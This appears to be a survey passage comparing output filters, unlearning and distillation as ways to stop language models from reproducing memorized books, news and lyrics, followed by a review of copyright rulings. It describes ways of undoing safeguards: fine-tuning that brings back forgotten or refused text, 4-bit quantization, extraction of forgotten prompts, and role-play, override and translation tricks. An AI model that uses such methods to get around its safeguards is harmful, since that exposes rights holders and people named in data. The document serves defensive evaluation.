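The results were different for random birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A model that has never seen the birthdays can score up to 31% on this test, so the latter two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. If so, tests like TOFU, which also add the facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look better than it is, because a novel that a company wants to remove usually got into the model during its main training.

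To check that their method could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger tested it on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then locked those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. But the test can't prove that a fact is gone, because if a model stored each fact in a separate place, retraining on some of them might not reveal the others.

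### Retraining on harmless text

Hu and colleagues undid unlearning by fine-tuning models on text that was related to the forgotten material but did not contain it. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes could therefore undo unlearning by accident.

In one experiment, researchers used several methods to make the model Zephyr unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. Then they fine-tuned it on general information from public articles and asked it 70 questions whose answers were not in that text. GPT-4 scored its replies from 1 to 10.

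| Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on public text | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 83% |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 85% |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 83% |

These figures come from unlearning with LoRA, a method that takes little compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA unlearning was especially easy to reverse, but unlearning that changed all the weights failed too. RMU was somewhat harder to reverse. After fine-tuning, an RMU model could again pick the right answer from a list, but the researchers could not get it to complete sentences about the forgotten subject.

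The researchers also tested whether a model could recover exact wording after unlearning. They trained a version of Llama 2 to memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, used unlearning to stop it from reciting the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. The facts contained no text from the excerpt, yet the model again recited parts of it word for word. This is the most direct evidence that unlearning can leave a memorized passage in the weights, but the experiment used only 15 prompts and a passage the researchers had deliberately trained the model to memorize.

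Hu and colleagues explain the effect with lists of first names. They trained a model on lists in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, and applied unlearning until it no longer produced the pair. Then they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". Unlearning had made both names less probable but had not removed the link between them, so when "Anthony" became more probable again, so did "Mark", although "Mark" was not in the new data. The pair came back in every test after 17 training steps if it had appeared seven times in each original list, but it never came back if it had appeared only once. Repetition therefore seems to make a text harder to unlearn as well as easier to memorize.

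Researchers disagree about what kind of text is most likely to bring a passage back. In the experiment with names, fine-tuning on related English text was far more effective at this than fine-tuning on gibberish. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. If that is right, a developer can't prevent relearning just by keeping the forgotten subject out of later fine-tuning data.

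Newer methods have the same weakness. *BLADE* (2026) introduces one that scored 0.01 on TOFU before any retraining, on a scale from 0 to 2 for how much the model still reveals, compared with 1.23 for NPO. But its results got worse after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten text. This test is weaker evidence than the others because the fine-tuning data contained the answers, so the model may partly have learned them again from that data.

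In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining easily reverses existing unlearning methods because these methods mostly change the few directions in which a model's internal signals vary strongly. They instead concentrate the changes in the many directions where the signals vary weakly, and report much greater resistance to retraining in tests on three datasets.

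### Rounding the weights

Sometimes forgotten text comes back without any training. To save memory, people often store a model's weights with fewer digits, which is called *quantization*. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit weight.

Suppose the values a quantized weight can take are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and unlearning changed a weight from 0.30 to 0.32. At 4 bits, both numbers round to 0.33, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, the steps are small enough to preserve it. Unlearning methods are designed to do little damage, so they tend to make many small changes like this.

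*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearned models behaved much the same at 8 bits as at full precision, but tended to recover what they had unlearned at 4 bits. They can't recover everything, because rounding the weights also damages the text the model originally memorized. On the news part of MUSE, a model that had never undergone unlearning scored 58.4 for reciting articles at full precision and 34.2 at 4 bits. Still, people who download open-weight models routinely shrink them to run on ordinary computers, and they could bring back a deleted text without noticing.

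### Unlearning can mark what it hides

An unlearned model may also reveal what its developer wanted it to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that looks for questions to which a model responds unusually. The attack needs only the access that paying customers have. It reconstructed many of the forgotten questions from models treated with NPO, even when the models no longer gave the answers.

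This resembles the leak from filters that Debenedetti and colleagues found, where blocking a string reveals that it was in the training data. If a person asks a company to remove a false accusation, somebody could use the attack to discover that the company had tried to make the model forget something about them.

### A writing exercise that brought back novels

Companies rely more often on refusal training than on unlearning to stop their chatbots from reciting books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily fine-tuning can undo this training. The experiment tested refusal training and related safeguards but not unlearning, so it doesn't show how a model would behave after unlearning.

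The researchers split 81 books by 47 contemporary authors into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and GPT-4o wrote a detailed summary of each excerpt. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn a summary back into an excerpt in the author's style, as a company might do to build a writing assistant. Finally, they gave the models summaries from books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 answers for each summary.

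The main measure is *book memorization coverage*, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in at least one answer:

1. A program finds every run of five or more consecutive words that an answer shares with the book, and marks those words in the book.
2. It unmarks runs that also appear in the summary, because the model could have copied them from the prompt.
3. It keeps what is left only if at least five words in a row remain.
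4. It combines the marks from all the answers and divides the number of marked words by the length of the book.

If an answer shares 12 consecutive words with the book and the first five also appear in the summary, the other seven count. If the five words that appear in the summary are in the middle, with three words before and four after, none of the 12 count.

Five-word matches can occur by chance, since a phrase like "at the end of the" could appear in any novel. Liu and colleagues therefore measured chance coverage by comparing books with answers that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. The average was 11.1%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored only 7.4% on the 81 books and never copied more than 26 words in a row, so it showed no sign of having memorized them.

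After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the three models averaged 48.5% on 51 books by other authors. The table shows this average and some of the highest results.

| Book | Model | Coverage | Share of the book in matches of at least 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
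| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Average of 51 books | all three | 48.5% | about 3% |

The last column is better evidence of copying, because a 50-word match is very unlikely to be an accident. Among the most heavily memorized books, the longest unbroken copy in a single answer was more than 460 words. But for the average book, more than three-quarters of the coverage came from matches of five to nine words. The coverage also combines 100 answers for each excerpt, and a user without the book would not know which parts of which answers were genuine.

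The detailed summaries do not seem to have supplied the copied text. Liu and colleagues found almost no connection between how much the models copied and how many words or names a summary shared with the original. The models also often recited the wrong part of the book. For GPT-4o, 40% of the copied runs longer than 20 words came from a different excerpt than the one in the prompt, usually one with a similar theme.

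To find out why fine-tuning had this effect, Liu's team tried other training texts and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Novels by Virginia Woolf, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's. The same number of machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long copies. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning brings back memorized text when the model has probably seen the training text before. This is plausible, but they tested it on only one book, and the machine-written stories were also simpler than real novels, so the style of the training text may have mattered as much as its familiarity.

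They could follow the whole process in Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released versions from before and after instruction tuning, which turns a model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | up to 92.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

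Instruction tuning reduced recall of some books to about the level of chance, but the memorized text was still in the weights. A later writing exercise in English brought most of it back, even for two French novels.

One safeguard, Google's recitation check, still worked after fine-tuning. It runs outside the model and returned empty answers for passages from *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and several other books, which lowered some of Gemini's scores.

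### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

If old knowledge stays in the weights, a developer could transfer the unlearned model's behaviour to new weights. *Distillation* does this by training a second model, the student, to match the probabilities of the first, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether the hidden knowledge stays behind in the teacher.

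The researchers first tested why ordinary unlearning fails. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model appeared to have unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

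Developers don't have a perfect teacher, because making one would require the retraining they want to avoid. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The students were much harder to retrain on the forgotten skill than their teachers, and in some cases almost as hard as models that had never learned it. The quality of the teacher mattered. RMU had damaged one teacher's remaining arithmetic, and its student resisted retraining less than the others did.

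Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it, then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

The weights stay the same when α is 0, and nothing of the old model remains when α and β are both 1. Between these settings, a higher α makes the model more resistant to retraining but makes the repair take longer.

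At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power. The developer also has to label only 0.01% of the training data as unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model would cost almost $9 million, so UNDO would cost between $5 million and $7 million if the same proportion held. That is far more than ordinary unlearning costs, and too expensive to repeat for every complaint about a single book.

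Most of these experiments used models with 100 million parameters, so the saving may not carry over to large ones. Lee and colleagues also tried a weaker setting to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model. The model resisted retraining better, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They attribute this to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. They tested removing languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, but not memorized books.

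### Keeping knowledge in removable weights

A developer can also reserve some of the weights, before training begins, for material that may need to be removed later. When the training program reaches a document labeled as such material, it updates only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets these weights to zero. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, *gradient routing*, in 2024.

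*Beyond Data Filtering*, which identified labelling as the main difficulty in cleaning training data, developed the idea further. Unlabelled documents on the same subject tend to end up in the reserved weights too, so the method can tolerate some labelling mistakes. In the paper's experiments, a model treated this way needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps as an RMU model to regain the removed knowledge. The models were small, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a commercial chatbot.

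The main drawback is that the developer has to choose the material in advance. That is possible for a subject such as weapons-related biology, and a company could keep the reserved weights for vetted users and delete them for everyone else. It is much harder for books, because the developer would need a separate set of weights for each publisher that might object. The method also doesn't help with a complaint about a model that already exists.

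## How do filters and unlearning compare on the same tests?

Most of the experiments described so far compared filters with other filters, or unlearning methods with each other. A developer choosing between the two needs tests of both on the same model and texts. Few researchers have run such tests, and their rankings disagree.

### Eight methods on the same news articles

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares filters and unlearning on copyrighted text, using a set of tests called CoTaEval. In the test scenario, a copyright owner has sent the developer a list of texts to block. A good fix would stop the model from copying these texts but leave it able to state the facts in them, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

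The researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on CNN news articles so that it would memorize the blocked texts. They then gave it the openings of 1,000 passages and compared its continuations with the originals.

Four of the eight methods leave the weights alone. A system prompt is a standing instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text, and the researchers reported the best of six wordings. Top-k perturbation adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest tokens. MemFree blocks listed n-grams. R-CAD, short for reversed context-aware decoding, looks up the blocked article closest to the prompt and runs the model twice for every token, with and without that article in view. It then lowers the scores of tokens that the article makes more likely:

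new score = (1 + α) × score without the article − α × score with the article,

where α sets the strength of the effect.

The other four methods are forms of unlearning: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and preference optimization. KL minimization keeps the model's predictions on other articles close to the original model's. Preference optimization, as used here, trains the model to answer "I don't know".

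The main score is a win rate, the chance that a method's output resembles the original less than another randomly chosen method's output does, on a random passage and one of eight similarity measures. The facts column gives a score out of 100 for answers to questions about the blocked articles. General knowledge is the percentage correct on a multiple-choice exam, and conversation is scored out of 10.

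| Method | Win rate | Facts kept | General knowledge | Conversation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
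| Preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

Unlearning methods had the two highest win rates, but all the unlearning methods also made the model worse at answering questions about the articles. Gradient difference cut the general knowledge score to 15.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model presumably often failed to give a valid answer. Preference optimization lost fewer facts from the blocked articles, but the model's score on articles that nobody had asked to block fell even further, from 40.6 to 24.7. Preference optimization also trains the model to say it doesn't know, which makes it closer to refusal training than to removal.

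MemFree did little harm, but it also had little benefit by this score. However, only two of the eight measures test for exact matches, which are all MemFree is designed to prevent. Five test for near copies and one for similar meaning. MemFree did well on exact matches but, as in earlier tests, badly on near copies.

R-CAD's perfect score for facts is misleading because the method turns off when no blocked article is close enough to the prompt, as happens with most short questions. When Wei and colleagues made sure it found the right article, the score fell from 40.5 to 5.7, because an article makes its own facts more likely as well as its wording. R-CAD also nearly halves the model's speed.

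Even perfect unlearning could also lose points on this test, because a model that had never seen an article wouldn't know facts that appear only there. Methods with a narrower aim, such as Obliviate, might do better, but CoTaEval didn't include them. It also left out NPO and RMU.

### When a keyword search beats unlearning

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried prompts and simple filters on three tests that other researchers had designed for unlearning.

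*Who's Harry Potter?* scores models on how familiar they seem with the Harry Potter books. A prompt telling Llama 2 7B to answer as if it had never known the books halved its score, but 20 steps of unlearning lowered it further. The prompt worked better on larger models and best on GPT-4, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of a better model. The prompt also reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning from 58% to 19%, while 120 steps of unlearning only reduced it to 56%.

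On TOFU, the test with invented authors, the prompt had no effect. A keyword search for the authors' names blocked every answer it should have when there were two authors to forget, and 92% when there were 20. It never interfered with questions about the other authors.

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Each answer is a single letter, which gives an output filter no content to check, so Thaker's team filtered the questions. A small model classified each question as suitable or unsuitable for a college exam. For unsuitable questions, the main model received an added instruction to answer wrongly.

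| WMDP and related questions | No fix | RMU | Question filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 47.5% |
| Hazardous computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% | 37.4% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 45.8% | 45.8% | 35.3% |
| Ordinary virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 48.2% |

RMU hid far more of the hazardous biology than the filter did, but it also wiped out the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, which the filter preserved.

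The TOFU result is better evidence about the test than about keyword searches. Nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, and no two authors share a name. Outside the test, people do share names, and ChatGPT's filter for "David Mayer" blocked answers about anyone called that. Thaker and colleagues themselves call keyword matching an unlikely method for real unlearning, and recommend using it to check whether a test is too easy.

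They also argue more strongly for filters that if people can only reach a model through a company's service, the output is what matters to them, and a filter can protect the output as well as unlearning can. This holds for the "honest but curious" users they had in mind, who ask about the forgotten subject but don't try to get around the safeguard.

A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that unlearning methods overfit to these tests too. Small, harmless changes to the questions brought back supposedly forgotten information or revealed damage that the original test had missed. The methods did worst on questions that involved both forgotten and retained material. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that the researchers surveyed, 82% used separate sets of questions for forgotten and retained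 material.

Later researchers have added prompts and filters to their comparisons. *GUARD* (2025) tests them alongside unlearning on TOFU, news articles and Harry Potter. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) lists methods that don't change the weights in a separate category, "inference-time controls".

### A test that tells refusal from forgetting

A test can measure the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, not just check the text it writes. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) used such a measure on TOFU to compare 12 methods that change the weights with several that don't.

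The researchers' own method, GUARD-IT, leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a question resembles the material to be forgotten, GUARD-IT rotates the model's internal signals away from the direction associated with that material. As a control, the researchers used the same trigger to add an instruction to refuse instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the refusal instruction scored 0.13 for forgetting and the rotation scored 0.68. An instruction to refuse hardly changes the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

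For the smaller of two sets of authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the behaviour of two GUARD-IT models from that of models that had never seen those authors. For the larger set, the test could distinguish the one-billion-parameter GUARD-IT model from one that had never seen them. Even a perfect result would not have shown that the information was gone, since GUARD-IT leaves it in the weights, as Turani and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure can distinguish a refusal from a deeper intervention, but it can't show whether the information has been removed or only suppressed.

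GUARD-IT was the only method that made the model forget a substantial amount in all six Llama tests without damaging it. Several weight-changing methods reduced the model's usefulness to zero. Others, including two versions of SimNPO (a variant of NPO) on the eight-billion-parameter model, beat GUARD-IT in particular tests.

### Why newer rankings disagree

BloomScrub, the filter that rewrites long quotations, did well in a longer version of CoTaEval's copying test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 New York Times articles and measured both the win rate and the longest exact match in any answer.

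| Method | Win rate | Longest match, in characters | Facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 542 | 47.9 |
| System prompt | 33.0% | 542 | 44.2 |
| MemFree | 44.7% | 73 | 45.0 |
| R-CAD | 54.8% | 291 | 47.9 |
| BloomScrub | 55.7% | 54 | 47.8 |

MemFree looks much better here than in CoTaEval. One reason is that a method's win rate depends on which methods it is compared with, and this comparison included no unlearning methods. Measuring the longest match also suits MemFree's purpose better. If one long quotation is enough to start a lawsuit, MemFree is safer than R-CAD, which copies less on average but allowed a match of 291 characters. On a second set of articles, from CNN, R-CAD had a higher win rate than BloomScrub (65.3% versus 52.7%), but its longest match was again much longer.

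Zhang and colleagues left out unlearning partly because CoTaEval had shown that it destroys useful knowledge. Their results therefore can't show whether BloomScrub is better than newer unlearning methods.

*CopyShield*, a master's thesis (Alshehyari, 2026), reached almost the opposite conclusion about changing the weights. Alshehyari fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to memorize five public-domain books and compared three defences. *Contrastive decoding* lowers the scores of tokens that are much more probable under this model than under a reference model trained without the books. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, fine-tunes the model to make answers that don't reproduce the books more likely relative to answers that do. *Activation intervention* uses a small classifier on the model's internal signals to detect a copy and stop it before it appears.

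| Defence | Reduction in near-verbatim copying | Question-answering ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | 23–27% | 79–82% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Activation intervention | 89% | 94.9% |

DPO did much better than the other two defences on both measures and caused no refusals. However, it did not reduce non-literal copying, which stayed at about 5% of answers. Activation intervention cut this to 0.5% but was wrongly triggered by 6% of factual questions. None of the three defences uses string matching, so the thesis doesn't show how DPO compares with MemFree or BloomScrub.

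Alshehyari added all five books to the models by fine-tuning, which may have helped DPO. Deeb and Roger suspected that facts added this way are easier to suppress than facts learned in the main training. But CoTaEval also added its articles by fine-tuning, so this can't explain why the two studies disagree about changing the weights. The studies did differ in their methods, texts and measures.

These comparisons are also limited because they tested unlearning only on models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. CoTaEval included a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a separate test without unlearning. He and colleagues tested models of about that size on novels the models had actually memorized, also without unlearning. In those tests, R-CAD closed at least 75% of the copying gap in four of the six pairings, MemFree in one and a system prompt in none. The models had not been trained to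 follow instructions, which probably put the system prompt at a disadvantage.

### How the ranking could change

Most of these tests assume a cooperative user. Pan and Wang (2026) show in *ICCU* how much the results depend on that assumption. Their filter groups the texts to be forgotten by topic, has a language model write a refusal rule for each group, and applies the rules to questions on similar topics. On English questions about 20 TOFU authors, the filter caught about 93%, while a simple classifier caught all of them. When the researchers translated the questions into Russian, the filter caught 94.5% and the classifier only 11%. The filter also withstood two common tricks, role-play and an order to ignore earlier instructions. Both leave the forbidden question readable, so they are easier to detect than an encoded question.

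Some users can get a model to leak information without a trick, just by asking again. *Leak@k* (2025) measures this by scoring the worst of *k* answers. On TOFU, a model treated with NPO scored 0.21 for leakage with one answer and 0.75 with 128. Some of this increase is chance, since a model retrained without the facts also rose from 0.17 to 0.62, but the gap between the two models more than tripled. An exact-match filter has an advantage here because it blocks a listed string however many times the user asks.

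The ranking changes if the developer releases the weights. Users could then run the model without MemFree, BloomScrub or ICCU, and it would score the same as the unprotected model. Unlearning would keep its effect until somebody fine-tuned the model or rounded its weights. When a company keeps the weights but lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, a filter has the advantage, as Google's recitation check did in the experiment with Murakami's novels.

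Unlearning is left out of the comparison when the copied text comes from a web search, because the article is in the prompt. CoTaEval tested this case separately by placing blocked news articles in the prompts of two Llama 2 models. With the seven-billion-parameter model, a system prompt had a win rate of 59.1% and MemFree 45.7%. With the 70-billion-parameter model, MemFree did better, at 62.8% against 28.4% for the system prompt. MemFree made both models somewhat worse at answering questions about the articles, probably because a good answer often repeats a few of their words.

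Developers also receive more than one removal request. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed up to ten books one after another from Llama 3.1 8B, and six from the seven-billion-parameter Mistral. Gradient ascent and gradient difference eventually ruined the models' general ability. With every unlearning method tested, including the researchers' own, some material from books removed earlier later came back. MemFree and system prompts did not ruin general ability, but the models' continuations still shared about as many words with the books as before. This word-overlap score, like CoTaEval's measures of near copies, changes little when MemFree breaks up exact quotations.

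Pan and Wang also applied several methods to three successive WMDP requests, for biology, computer security and chemistry. In the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3, gradient ascent and NPO reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to about the level of guessing, but they also reduced general knowledge from 75% to about 25%. ICCU suppressed the hazardous answers about as well and kept general knowledge at 73%. In a longer test on TOFU, ICCU's refusal rates for earlier requests hardly changed over 20 requests.

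Some filters work less well as the list grows. Thaker's team also used Llama 2 7B to check whether each answer mentioned any of the listed authors. With two names on the list, the system answered 75% of the questions about other authors correctly. With ten names, it answered only 10% correctly, because the small model blocked almost everything. A Bloom filter with enough space doesn't have this problem, but CoTaEval didn't test how longer lists affect any of its methods.

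Requests can also be withdrawn, for example when a publisher grants a licence. With ICCU, the developer deletes the rules for that publisher's books. After unlearning, the developer could restore an older copy of the weights, but would have to repeat every other removal made since.

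## What do courts and regulators ask developers to do?

A working filter is enough if the law only forbids giving copies to users, but it doesn't help if the law treats the model itself as a copy, because the text is still in the weights. Courts have taken both approaches to copyright, and regulators have taken both to personal data.

### Fair use in the United States

US developers who copy books or articles to train a model rely mainly on *fair use*, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The purpose counts in a developer's favour if it is "transformative", meaning the developer does something new with the work instead of offering a substitute for it.

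A 2015 precedent involved Google, which had scanned millions of books to build a search engine that showed only short snippets. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, and people searching on the authors' behalf could piece together no more than 16% of a book. A federal appeals court in New York ruled that the scanning and the snippet display were fair use, although Google kept complete copies on its servers.

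Judge William Alsup applied similar reasoning to Claude in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. The authors who sued said Anthropic's models had memorized their books almost word for word, and Alsup assumed this was true. But they did not claim that any user had received a copy, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and the public to prevent copies from reaching users. Alsup compared this software to Google's limits on snippets and ruled the training was fair use. He added that the authors would have a different case if copies had reached users.

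A filter was enough in *Bartz*, even though Judge Alsup assumed that the model contained the books, but nobody had challenged how well the filter worked. Within three months, researchers got past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals and extracted almost all of a Harry Potter novel. Alsup also ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated books, whatever its models did with them. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete the models.

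Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta releases the weights of its Llama models, so it can't rely on a filter. Instead, it had trained the models further to discourage copying. Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with adversarial prompts. In Lemley and Cooper's test, Llama failed to reproduce *Sandman Slim*, a book by Richard Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs. The result might have been different with a plaintiff such as J. K. Rowling, who would have had much better evidence of copying.

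Chhabria also warned that training could be unlawful if it let a company flood the market with competing works, but found that the authors had offered too little evidence of this. A filter can't prevent that harm, because a competing novel doesn't have to share any sentences with the originals.

The first US appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence, on September 29, 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The tool competed with Westlaw but did not show the headnotes to users, so filtering its output would not have helped. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for holding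 that the headnotes are copyrightable. The case is less relevant to chatbots than to search tools, since Ross's product retrieved court decisions and did not write new text.

The US Copyright Office advises Congress but can't bind the courts. In a pre-publication report released in May 2025, it concluded that copying whole works for training may count less heavily against a developer if effective safeguards limit what the model can output. But it also saw a strong argument that copying a model's weights means copying any works the model has memorized. On that view, a filter could help a company that runs its own model, but a company that publishes the weights would distribute the memorized text with every download.

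### Safeguards that developers have promised

Music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025, long before any ruling on Claude's training, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that requires Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers find that the safeguards aren't working, they can notify Anthropic, which has to investigate and respond. The court can settle any dispute.

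The agreement lets Anthropic change its safeguards as long as they don't become materially less effective, so the company could replace a filter with unlearning, or the reverse. This flexibility is sensible given how quickly methods change, but the publishers have to find many of the gaps themselves. The agreement also left the main dispute open. In March 2025 Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics while the case continued, because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm.

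The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, makes a similar demand of companies that choose to sign it. They can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter has five measures:

1. Write a copyright policy and keep it up to date.
2. Collect only lawfully accessible material from the web, without getting around paywalls or other technical barriers.
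3. Respect machine-readable notices in which owners forbid the use of their work.
4. Use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to stop models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and forbid infringing uses in the terms of service.
5. Name a contact person and accept complaints from copyright owners.

The fourth measure doesn't specify whether the safeguard should be a filter or a change to the weights. However, it also applies when a developer supplies its model to another company, which may not run the developer's filters. For models under an open-source licence, the code allows the developer to use the documentation to warn users about infringing uses, instead of forbidding those uses in the terms. The technical safeguard still has to work, which in practice probably means it has to be in the weights. Meta declined to sign the code.

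### Answers based on live web pages

A European case about Google's Gemini shows that a filter for exact wording may not be enough even when the law applies only to outputs. The Hungarian publisher Like Company complained that the chatbot reused its news articles. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, recommended that the judges focus on Gemini's answers. The judges don't have to follow this advice.

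In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar argues that anyone may repeat the facts in a news story, but that a chatbot's answer can infringe a press publisher's rights if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. An answer can also infringe if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall. He would hold the provider liable if such copying was inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

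Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that paraphrasing alone doesn't make an answer lawful under this test. A filter like MemFree would let a close paraphrase through. Unlearning wouldn't help either, because Gemini finds the article on the web while answering.

The example Like Company gave seems weak. A user asked Gemini to summarize an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's answer described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide and critics who feared for the environment, but the article mentioned neither. Szpunar thought this answer probably did not infringe.

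### Is the model itself a copy?

A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that a model can contain an unlawful copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known authors. GEMA argued that ChatGPT had memorized the lyrics and reproduced large parts verbatim in response to simple questions (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

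According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

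EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them, unless the owners have opted out. The Munich judges held that this exception did not cover memorization. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the ruling as still allowing training, as long as it doesn't lead to memorization. This condition is hard to meet because even models trained on carefully deduplicated data memorize some text.

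A filter could stop ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics but would leave them in the model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model but still made them responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests combining filters with licences or retraining.

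MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* argues that unlearning, and training methods that skip some tokens, could also matter for the court's reasoning. Whether unlearning would be enough depends on how a court tests for memorization. Suppressing the lyrics may be enough if the court only tries simple prompts, but if it accepts any method of recovery, GEMA could fine-tune the model on other songs and see whether the lyrics come back.

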